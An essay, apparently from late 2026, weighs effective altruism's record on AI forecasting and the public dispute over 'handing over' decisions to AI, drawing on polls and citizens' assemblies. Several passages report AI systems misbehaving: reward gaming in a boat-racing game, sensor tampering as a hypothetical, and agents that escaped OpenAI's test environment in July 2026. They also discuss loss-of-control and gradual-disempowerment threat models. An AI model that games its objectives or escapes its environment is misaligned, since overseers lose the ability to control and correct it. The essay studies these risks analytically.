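Defenders of effective altruism can admit all the failures at OpenAI and FTX and still say that the movement anticipated the rise of AI when most people didn't. In the summer of 2015, effective altruists were already discussing an AI takeover at their conferences, and some of them soon staked their careers on the possibility. At the time, OpenAI didn't exist, nobody had invented the transformer (the design behind today's language models), and banks and insurers weren't preparing for a shock from AI. Defenders argue that anyone who dismissed effective altruists then should trust them more now.

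Effective altruists debated this argument among themselves in 2026. Some sceptics conceded that they had badly underestimated AI progress, but still doubted that the movement had made AI any safer. Forecasts that give dates mostly test claims about AI progress, not claims about the movement's effect on safety.

### Warnings from before ChatGPT

A general fear of intelligent machines is little evidence of foresight, since it was already familiar when *2001: A Space Odyssey* came out in 1968. Karnofsky's forecast of May 2016 is more useful because it gave a probability and a deadline. He saw at least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI within twenty years. He called this view moderately robust, and was highly confident only that the chance was at least 1 per cent. One way AI could meet his definition was by doing the work behind most of the world's full-time jobs, unaided and at about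 the cost of employing people. The deadline is 2036, so it is too early to judge the forecast.

Karnofsky was bolder than Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher who had compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, but no bolder than the specialists in the survey he considered most useful. Their median answer gave a 10 per cent chance that AI could do most human jobs by 2024. Karnofsky distrusted such surveys because he thought people answered them off the cuff. He relied more on long conversations with technical advisers, especially three friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, including Dario Amodei. Since some specialists also saw the possibility, the movement was more unusual for spending money and careers on it.

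When Carlsmith joined Open Philanthropy in 2019, its researchers were investigating hypotheses that somebody summed up as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". Carlsmith calls this focus prescient, which is fair for "soon". "Fast" concerned how quickly AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, "big" concerned explosive economic growth, and "bad" concerned catastrophe. It's too early to give these three much credit, because by late 2026 AI had not multiplied the growth rate or disempowered any government.

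The warnings about systems gaming their objectives have held up better. Karnofsky's example was a system that tampers with the sensor reporting its reward. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk given at the movement's 2016 conference, discussed how to make advanced systems act as their designers intend, assuming that they would resemble the machine learning systems of the day. Within months OpenAI had a harmless example of gaming. Its researchers rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, and the program steered in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly, without finishing the race. The agents that escaped OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 came much closer to what Karnofsky had feared. Still, this behavior was foreseeable, since people also game measures, as pupils do when they study for the test. And people haven't permanently lost control of such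 a system, which was the worst part of Karnofsky's story.

### Biological anchors

Open Philanthropy's most detailed forecast of transformative AI was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, one of its researchers. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train such a system, and how soon anybody could afford that much. She based her estimates on reference points, or "anchors", from biology. Some came from the processing power of the human brain. A far larger one, about 10⁴⁵ operations, was an estimate of the computation done by all animal brains during evolution. Training GPT-3, then the most advanced language model, had taken about 10²³ operations. She weighted the anchors by plausibility and projected how soon bigger budgets, cheaper chips and better algorithms would make the training affordable.

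Cotra's test for "transformative" AI was demanding. She explained in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) that the economy would have to grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. She put the chance of this at roughly 15 per cent by 2036, with a median date of about 2050, as she recalled in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022).

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review from February 2026, praises Cotra's method. AI did improve mainly through more computation, and her estimates of spending and chip prices were close. Her big mistake was expecting algorithms to become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200 per cent. Overall, she expected the effective computation available for training to grow about 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. If AI needed a trillion times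 more effective computation than GPT-3, reaching that level would take about 22 years at her rate and 12 at the actual one. When John Crox put the newer figures into a later version of the model, he got a date of 2030.

Cotra had acknowledged that she spent the least time on algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research correctly guessed that they would improve faster than she assumed, and complained that she had treated such rates as fixed numbers, which made the forecast overconfident. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defended the method as a way to set limits on the plausible dates. The method also did poorly at setting the early limit, because it gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as the current median forecast.

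By August 2022 Cotra had moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, as Stein-Perlman (2022) noted in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*, and raised the chance by 2036 to 35 per cent. She had come to think that AI able to speed up AI research would be enough to bring it about. Her update also lists her own biases. She was tempted to move too little, because a large revision would make her earlier forecast look unreasonable. In the other direction, most of her friends expected AI soon, and for two years she had constantly heard that her dates were too late and hardly ever that they were too early.

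Cotra again underestimated the pace of AI progress in January 2026, when she forecast that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. The best figure then was about five hours. METR soon measured a new model at about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. In March, in a Planned Obsolescence post titled *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra guessed that the figure would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

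Critics often accuse effective altruists of hyping AI. Cotra's errors are good evidence against that, because her forecasts were too late. But the errors also weaken any claim to exceptional foresight, since a forecast can be twenty years too late and still look visionary beside people who made no forecast.

### Scoring a probability

One event is not enough to judge a forecaster, because something with a 10 per cent chance sometimes happens. Tournaments therefore score forecasters over many events, using the Brier score. For each event, this is the squared difference between the forecast, given as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

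Suppose a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain on each of ten days, and it rains on seven. She scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 on each wet day and 0.7² = 0.49 on each dry one, for an average of 0.21. Saying 50 per cent every day would average 0.25, and saying 100 per cent every day would average 0.30, because each of the three dry days would then carry a penalty of a full point.

*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) cautions that questions in forecasting tournaments are much more clear-cut than real decisions. It's harder to write a question about whether a company has been "responsible" with AI than one about whether it rained, which everyone can agree on.

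### Specialists against superforecasters

In 2011 the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers entered a forecasting contest run by a US intelligence agency. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) recounts how they picked the most accurate 2 per cent of their volunteers, called them superforecasters, put them in teams, and beat the agency's own analysts. Tetlock now heads the Forecasting Research Institute, a Coefficient grantee.

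In 2022 the institute asked 80 superforecasters and 89 specialists to make forecasts about threats to humanity, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Participants first made forecasts alone, then debated in separate groups of superforecasters and specialists. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the next stage, in which the organisers merged groups of each type and had everyone debate and forecast again.

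By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the 172 questions, and it published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong ...*. The table shows the probability each group had given to the results AI later achieved.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
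| Its score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat each row as a yes-or-no question, the specialists' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. Both scores are far worse than a forecaster would get by answering 50 per cent every time. The specialists were less wrong, which supports the people who expected rapid progress. But the four results are closer to one test than to four, because they all depended on how fast language models improved.

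Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Specialists expected too much progress in green technology, for example. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Perhaps specialists tend to expect quick progress in whatever they study, and AI happened to be a field that did progress quickly, but two fields are too few to tell. Individuals in both groups easily beat members of the public, but did not beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

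The tournament also gives no reason to prefer either group's view of the long run. According to Longterm Wiki, the specialists put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38 per cent. The institute found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their beliefs about such risks. The tournament compared specialists with generalists, and many participants may have had no connection to effective altruism, so the specialists' lead on AI can't automatically be credited to the movement.

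### Which forecasts people remember

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for longer than almost anyone, thinks the movement's record is bad. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* (2025), he argues that Open Philanthropy let two mistaken views guide its funding: that AGI was probably 30 years away, and that the risk of ruin was under 10 per cent. He suspects its staff unconsciously adopted beliefs that would appeal to funders and friends. Cotra's account of her own incentives makes that believable but doesn't establish it.

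Some readers defended the dates. One pointed out that by Cotra's strict economic test, 2050 could still be about right. Another had asked eight people at Bostrom's Oxford institute in 2017 for their median dates for AGI, and they answered 2024, 2032, 2034 (three times), 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle answer, 2034, now looks impressive, but the answers span 55 years, so whenever AGI arrives, somebody in the group will probably have come close, and people will remember that person. The reader also shared these answers in this debate only eight years after collecting them. In the LessWrong copy of the same discussion, a reader recalls a private talk in 2018 at which people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality, which kept outsiders from seeing their forecasts and giving them credit.

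Some forecasts have also been too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, had superintelligence arriving in 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* later put the progression from fully automated coding to superintelligence between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Months after that, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasters' dates for automated coding earlier again. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave that about a 6 per cent chance. Both organisations belong to the small world of AI safety, so if the prediction fails, the movement could remember only Redwood's scepticism.

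The most important prediction, that AI will cause a catastrophe, may be impossible to score. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this complaint about Yudkowsky's case for catastrophe in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They have a stake in the answer, since they published the piece on the website of Mechanize, a company whose work, they say, critics accuse of endangering the world. But the difficulty is real. In January 2026 Cotra put the chance of an unrecoverable loss of control within the year at 0.5 per cent, according to a summary of her Planned Obsolescence forecast. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecast. If the year ends safely, her squared error will be 0.000025, compared with 0 for someone who called the event impossible, and we can learn nothing from that difference.

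### Foreseeing a technology and knowing what to do

Two people who agree on when AGI will arrive can still disagree about whether to build it. One might found a company to build it carefully while the other campaigns to ban it. We can't use their accuracy about dates to decide which of them to follow.

To choose a policy, we need to know how likely a disaster is with it and without it, but we can check only one of those forecasts against what happens. Suppose a forecaster thinks a licensing law would cut the chance of a serious AI accident over five years from 20 per cent to 10, and the case for the law rests on that reduction. If the government passes the law and no accident happens in that time, we can score the 10 per cent forecast but not the 20 per cent one.

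The sceptics in the 2026 debate were strongest on whether the movement had reduced risk. They argued that companies would have studied their models' inner workings anyway, because customers don't want a product they can't rely on. A harsher version of the argument is that people who worried about AI early made the race start sooner by interesting founders and investors in AGI. Defenders answered that the movement's members had helped to staff government AI safety institutes and outside evaluators such as METR, often taking lower-paid jobs to do so. That is a real contribution of effort, but we would have to know what those institutes have prevented to count it as a reduction in risk. Open Philanthropy was right that OpenAI might matter enormously, but people still disagree about whether its grant to OpenAI helped.

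### A hearing, some weight, or authority

People who took advanced AI seriously in 2015 were closer to the truth than those who laughed at them. Their record easily justifies a hearing, and a government that refused them one now would be repeating a mistake.

The record also justifies giving effective altruists some weight as advisers, more on some questions than others. The tournament results suggest listening to specialists before generalists about what AI will be able to do next year. They give no grounds for choosing between the specialists' 3 per cent and the generalists' 0.38 per cent as the chance that AI will cause extinction this century. A minister would do best to ask safety researchers, superforecasters and sceptics for dated probabilities, publish them, and use the median, because the median forecast in the tournament was more accurate than the typical individual's by about a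 standard deviation.

A record of accurate predictions does not give a forecaster the authority to decide what to do. A meteorologist who has correctly predicted the last five hurricanes should be able to reach the mayor at any hour, and the mayor would be negligent to ignore her. But the mayor still decides whether to evacuate, because that depends on what the residents are prepared to lose, and they can vote the mayor out.

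Someone who favours epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, might argue that scored forecasts provide the test of knowledge it has always lacked. These scores measure accuracy about events, which AI models can also achieve. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI models are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If accuracy gave anyone the right to decide for others, those models would have as strong a claim to that right as the people who predicted their development.

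## Beliefs about handing decisions to AI, compared with public opinion

Some people who build advanced AI expect it to end up with the power to decide for others, whether or not anyone has a right to give it that power. This became a public dispute in November 2026, when leaders of rival companies criticised the idea of a handover and many people thought they meant Anthropic. The dispute is relevant to effective altruism's claim to guide AI because a small group can more easily justify deciding for everyone else if it wants roughly what they want.

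### How far the movement resembles the public

Effective altruists aren't representative of any country's population. Forlini cites a 2024 survey from the movement's forum in which 68.8 per cent of respondents were men, 75 per cent were white and 70 per cent leaned left. Their average age was 32.4, and they were highly educated.

These percentages describe only the people who answered. Effective altruism has no membership list from which to draw a random sample, so surveys rely on people who hear about them and choose to reply. People who no longer call themselves effective altruists probably won't reply.

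An unusual demographic makeup doesn't by itself produce very unusual opinions. Suppose 30 per cent of men and 10 per cent of women favour some policy. Support would be 20 per cent in an evenly split population and 24 per cent in a group with the movement's share of men. Larger differences are more likely to come from the arguments that drew members to the movement and the people they spend time with after joining.

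Tao Lin, who works on Anthropic's safeguards team, gave an extreme example of the second. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) recounts that Lin told an interviewer AI would leave nearly everyone permanently unemployable, and that people should be angry at him for developing it. He said their anger didn't worry him: "We live in a bubble. I won't meet those people." Lin is one researcher, and he may not be an effective altruist, but his remark suggests that some developers hear little from the people their work affects.

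### The Axios report

In *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, published by Axios on 25 November, Mills (2026) reported that many people inside Anthropic think humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than any human. Her main evidence came from unnamed people familiar with discussions at the company, who described a consensus "among some employees" that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over authority. It is unclear from that phrase how many employees hold this view.

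Mills also cited an old Anthropic slide, made public through a lawsuit, that described the better future the company hoped for as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, dates the slide to 2023 and doubts that it went through full corporate approval. The slide shows that someone at Anthropic once thought this was a good way to put it, but it is weak evidence of what the company wants now.

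The rest of the evidence was Dario Amodei's public remarks. In February 2026 he told The New York Times that people would want to leave decisions to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". The same month he told CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. In November 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and give orders to the humans working on them. In a 2024 essay he described a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in humans.

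Only the last of these comes close to a full handover, and Amodei offered it as one possibility, adding that the AI systems might derive their judgements from human values. Humans can still own a laboratory where an AI directs the research, and a government can still order a properly working autonomous weapon to stand down. On the other side, Mills also reported Amodei's remark that people will often want to "stay in charge" even where they would decide worse than AI, and Anthropic's statement that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

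### Governing and performing tasks

Amodei replied on X the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will to AI. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei wrote AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Amodei compared rule by AI with autocracy, arguing that a dictator may decide faster than a parliament, but that doesn't justify giving up self-determination.

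Anthropic's CEO accused Axios of confusing letting AI govern society, which he opposes, with letting AI complete a particular task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, the CEO thinks more automation of such tasks is clearly desirable in many cases and will save many lives. He would slow or stop some uses to protect jobs or to keep AI from developing stronger AI by itself.

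The distinction works well for cars. A passenger in a driverless taxi has given up steering but still chooses the destination, and the city can ban the taxi. Being safer doesn't entitle a driver to decide where the passengers go, and a large part of governing is deciding which goals to pursue. This is missing from an argument that Mills attributes to supporters of handover. They say that people should drive much less once driverless cars are safer than human drivers, and that refusing to give AI control would be irrational once it is better than people at preventing disasters.

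The distinction is harder to apply when many tasks add up. Suppose a city lets an AI system draft its budget, then assess its taxes, then choose which restaurants to inspect, while the mayor signs everything. If after ten years nobody at city hall can draft a budget without the system, or explain why it produced one budget rather than another, the mayor can still legally refuse to sign but has little idea what would happen if she did. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears something similar on a larger scale, with people no longer understanding finance, politics or science.

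*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains how whole societies could reach that point without anyone choosing it. It argues that governments, economies and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they couldn't function without them. A state needs workers to pay taxes, and a company needs staff and customers. If AI does the work more cheaply, these institutions depend less on people. Managers and officials who insist on keeping people involved lose out to those who don't. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits has less reason to care whether its citizens are content. Rich AI companies can then influence politics and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse.

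On this account, people could permanently lose control through a series of steps that each automate a task, an outcome Kulveit and colleagues call an existential catastrophe. Their argument shows that opposing government by AI may not prevent it if one task after another is still automated, though it doesn't show that Amodei secretly favours handover. Whether people could still take a task back is a better test than whether AI performs it.

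Amodei would set his firmest limit at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement. He wrote that "we may want limits" on it and that he doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models by itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). He didn't specify where the limits should be. Meanwhile, Claude is writing more of Anthropic's code. The company disclosed in June that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into its codebase, 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026) reported. The Straits Times, citing Anthropic's listing documents, puts the figure at over 90 per cent for September. Writing code isn't the same as deciding what to build, so these figures don't prove that Anthropic has passed its own limit,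 but outsiders can't tell how close it is until Amodei specifies that limit.

### Likely, acceptable or desirable

Much of the confusion comes from failing to distinguish whether a handover is likely, whether it would be acceptable, and whether it would be desirable. A doctor can think a patient will probably die without accepting or wanting the death.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser on AI, distinguishes the first claim from the third. He wrote an essay called *The Silent Consensus* and lectured on the subject at Harvard in October 2026. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he thinks most people in the industry expect AI to take increasing control of companies and governments. He said they agree because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable",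 not because they think it is good. Ball rejects both the outcome and the idea that it is inevitable. He argued that someone who held the consensus view five or ten years ago would have expected today's AI to have caused far more unemployment than it has.

That is decent evidence that institutions change more slowly than technologists expect, but it doesn't show that they will stop changing before they hand decisions over to AI. Ball acknowledged that he could be wrong. He said that if companies run entirely by AI began to outcompete those run by people, many basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned.

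The writer Ruxandra Teslo heard all three claims in conversations after moving to San Francisco. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes a man who builds AI at one of the large companies and sees no alternative to rule by a benevolent AI once superintelligence exists. He told her this wasn't his preferred outcome, but it was much better than everyone dying. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, is more positive. In an essay on handover that Teslo discusses, he says that if people had satisfied themselves that a godlike AI was fully aligned with human values, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's.

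| | Is handover likely? | Is it acceptable? | Is it desirable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | A substantial risk | No | No |
| Ball | Not inevitable | No | No |
| The AI developer whom Teslo quotes | Yes, once superintelligence exists | Yes, because extinction is worse | No |
| Alexander | His argument doesn't depend on it | Yes, if the AI is fully aligned | Yes, on the same condition |

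Alexander's condition is very demanding. Teslo asks how anybody could establish that an AI was benevolent. People would have to get this right before handing over power, since they might be unable to correct a mistake afterwards. Teslo also asks where most of humanity would get a chance to consent. Alexander's "we" determine to "our own satisfaction" that the system is safe, but a small group of specialists would presumably do the checking.

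A few people go further than handing decisions to AI and would let humanity disappear if something better replaced it. Utilitarian arguments about blissful AIs can lead to that view. Teslo has overheard people defend it, but says it doesn't seem popular even in San Francisco.

### How many people favour it?

The most widely repeated estimate is that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover, with a higher share inside AI companies. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, attributes it to Teslo. Teslo drew on conversations in San Francisco, where she had lived for three weeks when she published her essay, so the estimate is an informal impression, not a survey result.

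Even a random sample of 30 safety researchers would give an imprecise estimate. If 35 per cent of them supported handover, the true share could be anywhere from about 18 to 52 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Teslo's acquaintances weren't a random sample, since newcomers to a city tend to meet friends of friends. She may also have remembered the conversations that shocked her better than the others.

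The word "support" is ambiguous, which is as much of a problem as the sampling. In a hypothetical group of 100 safety researchers, 60 might think handover is likely, 35 might accept it to avoid extinction, and 10 might want it. A journalist could honestly report any of these numbers as the level of support, depending on how she worded the question.

There seems to be no survey that could settle this. Such a survey would need to ask about the three claims separately, distinguish a trial that people could end from a permanent transfer of power, and sample effective altruists, safety researchers and company staff separately. It would also need to keep answers anonymous, since few employees of a company that had just listed its shares would openly say they wanted AI to rule the world. Ball told Axios that the silent consensus is "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", which is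 consistent with Teslo's impression, but neither is based on a count.

### Does Amodei's denial settle the question?

Williams doesn't believe the denial. He argues that readers can reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. He also says that handover is a mainstream idea among effective altruists, and that effective altruists are highly influential at the company.

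The colleagues' statements are relevant to what Anthropic might do, since Amodei can't run it alone, but they're weak evidence of what Amodei himself believes. Anthropic's staff also don't all agree. Mowshowitz reports that Jan Leike, who joined Anthropic in 2024 to work on alignment, has disavowed the silent consensus. Mowshowitz also checked Amodei's denial against Amodei's other public statements and found it consistent with them. The closest he found to the view that Axios described was the 2023 slide, which Amodei didn't make.

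Mowshowitz has a different worry. Apart from not building superintelligent AI, he knows of no plan to avoid handover that isn't unstable or worse. He says the companies' leaders know that people don't want a handover, so they talk about human control and democracy and hope that somebody works out the details later. If he's right, a chief executive could sincerely oppose handover and still bring it about. One could reply that engineers often start before they've solved every problem, and that the computer scientist Boaz Barak has at least sketched an approach, in which people use trustworthy AI systems to monitor and restrain the others. But Barak's approach would need a limit on the speed of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set one.

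A chief executive who opposes handing decisions to AI on democratic grounds should also be willing to submit to democratic decisions, but Amodei's record on this is mixed. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) collects his statements. In February he suggested that representative governments might have input into the document that sets out Claude's values, but not yet, because legislation is so slow. In September CBS asked whether he would give up the technology to the government. He said he would, to "the right combination of governments", then said he didn't know about "handing over" and preferred some form of joint oversight. That would take years to arrange, and he thinks powerful AI could arrive in 2027.

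If both of Amodei's timetables are right, the technology will arrive before the governments are in place. Lovely concludes that Amodei would never accept a fully subordinate position to any government. The quotations don't prove this, because someone can be reluctant to hand a company to one government and still obey the law. They do support the narrower criticism that Amodei wants democratic control of AI eventually but keeps building it in the meantime.

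### The rivals' interest in the dispute

The loudest critics of handover in November compete with Anthropic. Three days before the Axios report, Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman had said earlier in the month that curing cancer in exchange for losing all agency would be "a terrible sales pitch". Neither named Anthropic. Mowshowitz thinks "top AI executives" in the Axios report was largely code for a line that often comes from OpenAI.

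Ball, too, works for a company involved in the dispute. When he launched his team's blog in August, he wrote that its posts give their authors' views and not the company's (Ball, 2026, *Introducing Intelligence Age*). There's no reason to doubt his sincerity, but he described the silent consensus at Harvard as a belief of the whole industry and to Axios as a belief in AI safety circles. The second description is more awkward for Anthropic than for OpenAI.

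Amodei had his own reasons to speak up, as Anthropic had been public for only six days and its shares had just fallen below their listing-day price. Mills also reports that some AI leaders privately worry that talk of handing over decisions will add to a political backlash against AI. Amodei accused his rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", since they repeat slogans about human control while selling the same kind of products as everyone else.

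Outsiders could check that charge better than they can check anyone's sincerity. They could compare how often each company's agents ask a person before spending money or deleting files, and how easily the person can undo what an agent has done. If OpenAI's and Meta's products turned out no more restrained than Anthropic's, the disagreement would be mostly about words. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" has admitted part of the difficulty, writing that it is easy to oppose a handoff in principle, but that organisations that embrace the machine future have tended to succeed, whatever goals they started with.

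### What Americans tell pollsters

Pollsters repeatedly asked Americans about AI in the autumn of 2026, and the answers were cautious. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers human survival and safety standards. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports Politico's poll on the danger to humanity. Teslo reports a survey in which the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked a representative sample of just over 2,000 American adults about the futures that AI companies describe as success.

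| Poll | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, October | AI is developing too fast | 64% |
| AP-NORC, October | It is extremely or very important that the government keeps AI under human control | About 80% |
| Quinnipiac, September | Concerned about a potential threat to human survival | 73% |
| Quinnipiac, September | Support independent safety standards for AI companies | 86% |
| Politico, September | AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 63% |
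| Blue Rose, November | Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Blue Rose, November | Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| Blue Rose, November | Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |

In the AP-NORC poll, 27 per cent thought AI was developing at about the right speed, and only 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. Both Democrats and Republicans expressed concern. Only about half said promoting innovation was highly important, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China, the Trump administration's main reason for opposing a slowdown.

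A random sample of 2,000 has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so sampling error can't explain majorities like these. The wording of the questions matters more, because "at least a moderate risk" might mean a 1 per cent chance to one person and a 30 per cent chance to another. The specialists in the 2022 forecasting tournament put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and some of them might have hesitated to call that moderate. The Politico result therefore doesn't show that the public is more frightened than the specialists. It also provides little evidence about the administration's campaign against effective altruism, because newspapers were reporting the poll by 16 September, when the campaign had barely begun.

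Poll results on slowing AI down are just as sensitive to how the question is asked. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from September, Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it, and were optimistic about scientific advances. Two months later, 58 per cent told Blue Rose that they would press a button to stop AI from advancing. Opinion may have hardened in between, but people who only want AI to slow down may well choose to stop it if they are offered no other way to slow it.

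The Blue Rose questions on handover have a similar weakness. "All major decisions" could include both whether a country goes to war and whether a hospital gives a patient a particular drug. Someone might want humans to make the first decision but be glad to leave the second to a machine. The question about a world run by superintelligent AI is closer to what supporters of handover mean by it, and it drew a smaller majority.

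### Where the movement and the public agree

The Pew Research Center allowed a fairer comparison by putting the same questions to 5,410 American adults and 1,013 people who work on AI for its 2025 report, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. Among the experts, 56 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. The two groups hardly differed on regulation, with 58 per cent of the public and 56 per cent of the experts more worried about too little government regulation than too much.

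Pew surveyed AI professionals generally, and most of them may have had no connection to effective altruism. Still, the answers show that people can hope for very different futures and want similar rules in the meantime. The same seems true of effective altruists and the public. Members of the movement have argued for safety standards, outside testing and the ability to slow down, and large majorities of Americans say they want such measures too.

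The public and effective altruists differ more in their reasons than in the policies they favor. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, says Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. AP-NORC's respondents cared as much about protecting workers as about keeping AI under human control, but jobs have never been effective altruism's main concern. The public may also be more cautious than effective altruists. A majority told Blue Rose they would stop AI today, while many effective altruists work for the companies advancing it.

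The AI safety community seems more open than the public to handing decisions to AI, but the size of the gap is uncertain. An informal guess puts support in the community at 30 to 40 per cent. That would leave 60 to 70 per cent who don't support it, close to the 59 per cent of Americans who reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI. The remaining 41 per cent of Americans includes some who had no opinion. On a separate Blue Rose question, about a world without work, 15 per cent were unsure. If the same share were unsure about living under a superintelligent AI, about 26 per cent would be open to it, and support in the safety community would be only 4 to 14 points higher than among the public.

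People's power to act on their views about handing decisions to AI matters more than the percentage of each group who hold them. A lorry driver in Minnesota who wants an AI to run the world can't do much about it, but a researcher who trains frontier models might be able to. People who want a handover disagree with most Americans wherever they work, and a public that wants humans to make all major decisions has good reason to ask which of those people can act on their views. Most of the effective altruism movement may fully agree with the public.

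### Agreement in a poll is not permission

Defenders of the movement could use these polls to answer the charge that it imposes its views on everyone else. If most Americans want AI to slow down, a company that delays a training run is doing what the majority wants. This is a reasonable reply to the complaint that effective altruists want something nobody else wants, but it doesn't answer the complaint about authority.

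People who support an idea in a poll haven't agreed to let a particular person carry it out. Before agreeing, they would want to know who that person is, what could go wrong and whether they could still change their minds. The 64 per cent who think AI is developing too fast didn't choose Amodei to slow it down. They didn't say by how much, or what they would give up in return, and they can't remove him if he changes course. The pollster also chose the question, and Lovely complains that AI companies ask people how they would adjust the technology but never whether it should exist.

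Lovely is sure that no public would vote to build superintelligent AI. The Blue Rose results don't settle this, since 45 per cent, less than a majority, said they wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist at all. Respondents didn't have to study the subject or hear the other side before answering, and some might change their minds in either direction.

The same objection applies to polls that show opposition to handover. The 68 per cent who want humans to make all major decisions have stated a preference, and no company has to follow it unless a legislature makes it law.

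A permanent handover to AI would be harder to authorise than almost anything else, even with a proper vote. Voters who choose a bad government can remove it a few years later. But if 51 per cent of voters gave an AI system final authority for good, neither the other 49 per cent nor people born later could ever reverse the decision. The system would also govern people far beyond the United States, which has about 4 per cent of the world's population.

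## Trials of public deliberation on AI

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lot who study and discuss an issue before making recommendations, whereas people polled about AI answer without that preparation. Cremer and Kemp wanted such assemblies to examine drastic policies for preventing human extinction, and companies and universities have tried related methods on AI since 2023. If ordinary people deliberate well, it becomes harder to argue that a few funders and founders must decide because nobody else understands the subject.

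### From a lottery to a list of proposals

A good example of the method is an assembly held in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025, described in the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses, and 734 people filled in a questionnaire. Of these, 177 were willing and available to attend for four days, and the organisers picked 40 of them.

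University-level education was more common among the volunteers (49 per cent) than among the 734 respondents (about 44 per cent). The organisers corrected for this with a weighted lottery, which gave volunteers from under-represented groups a better chance of selection, and the share among the final 40 was 37.5 per cent. But weighting could not remove the self-selection, because all 40 came from the 2.5 per cent of invited people who were willing to give up two weekends to talk about AI.

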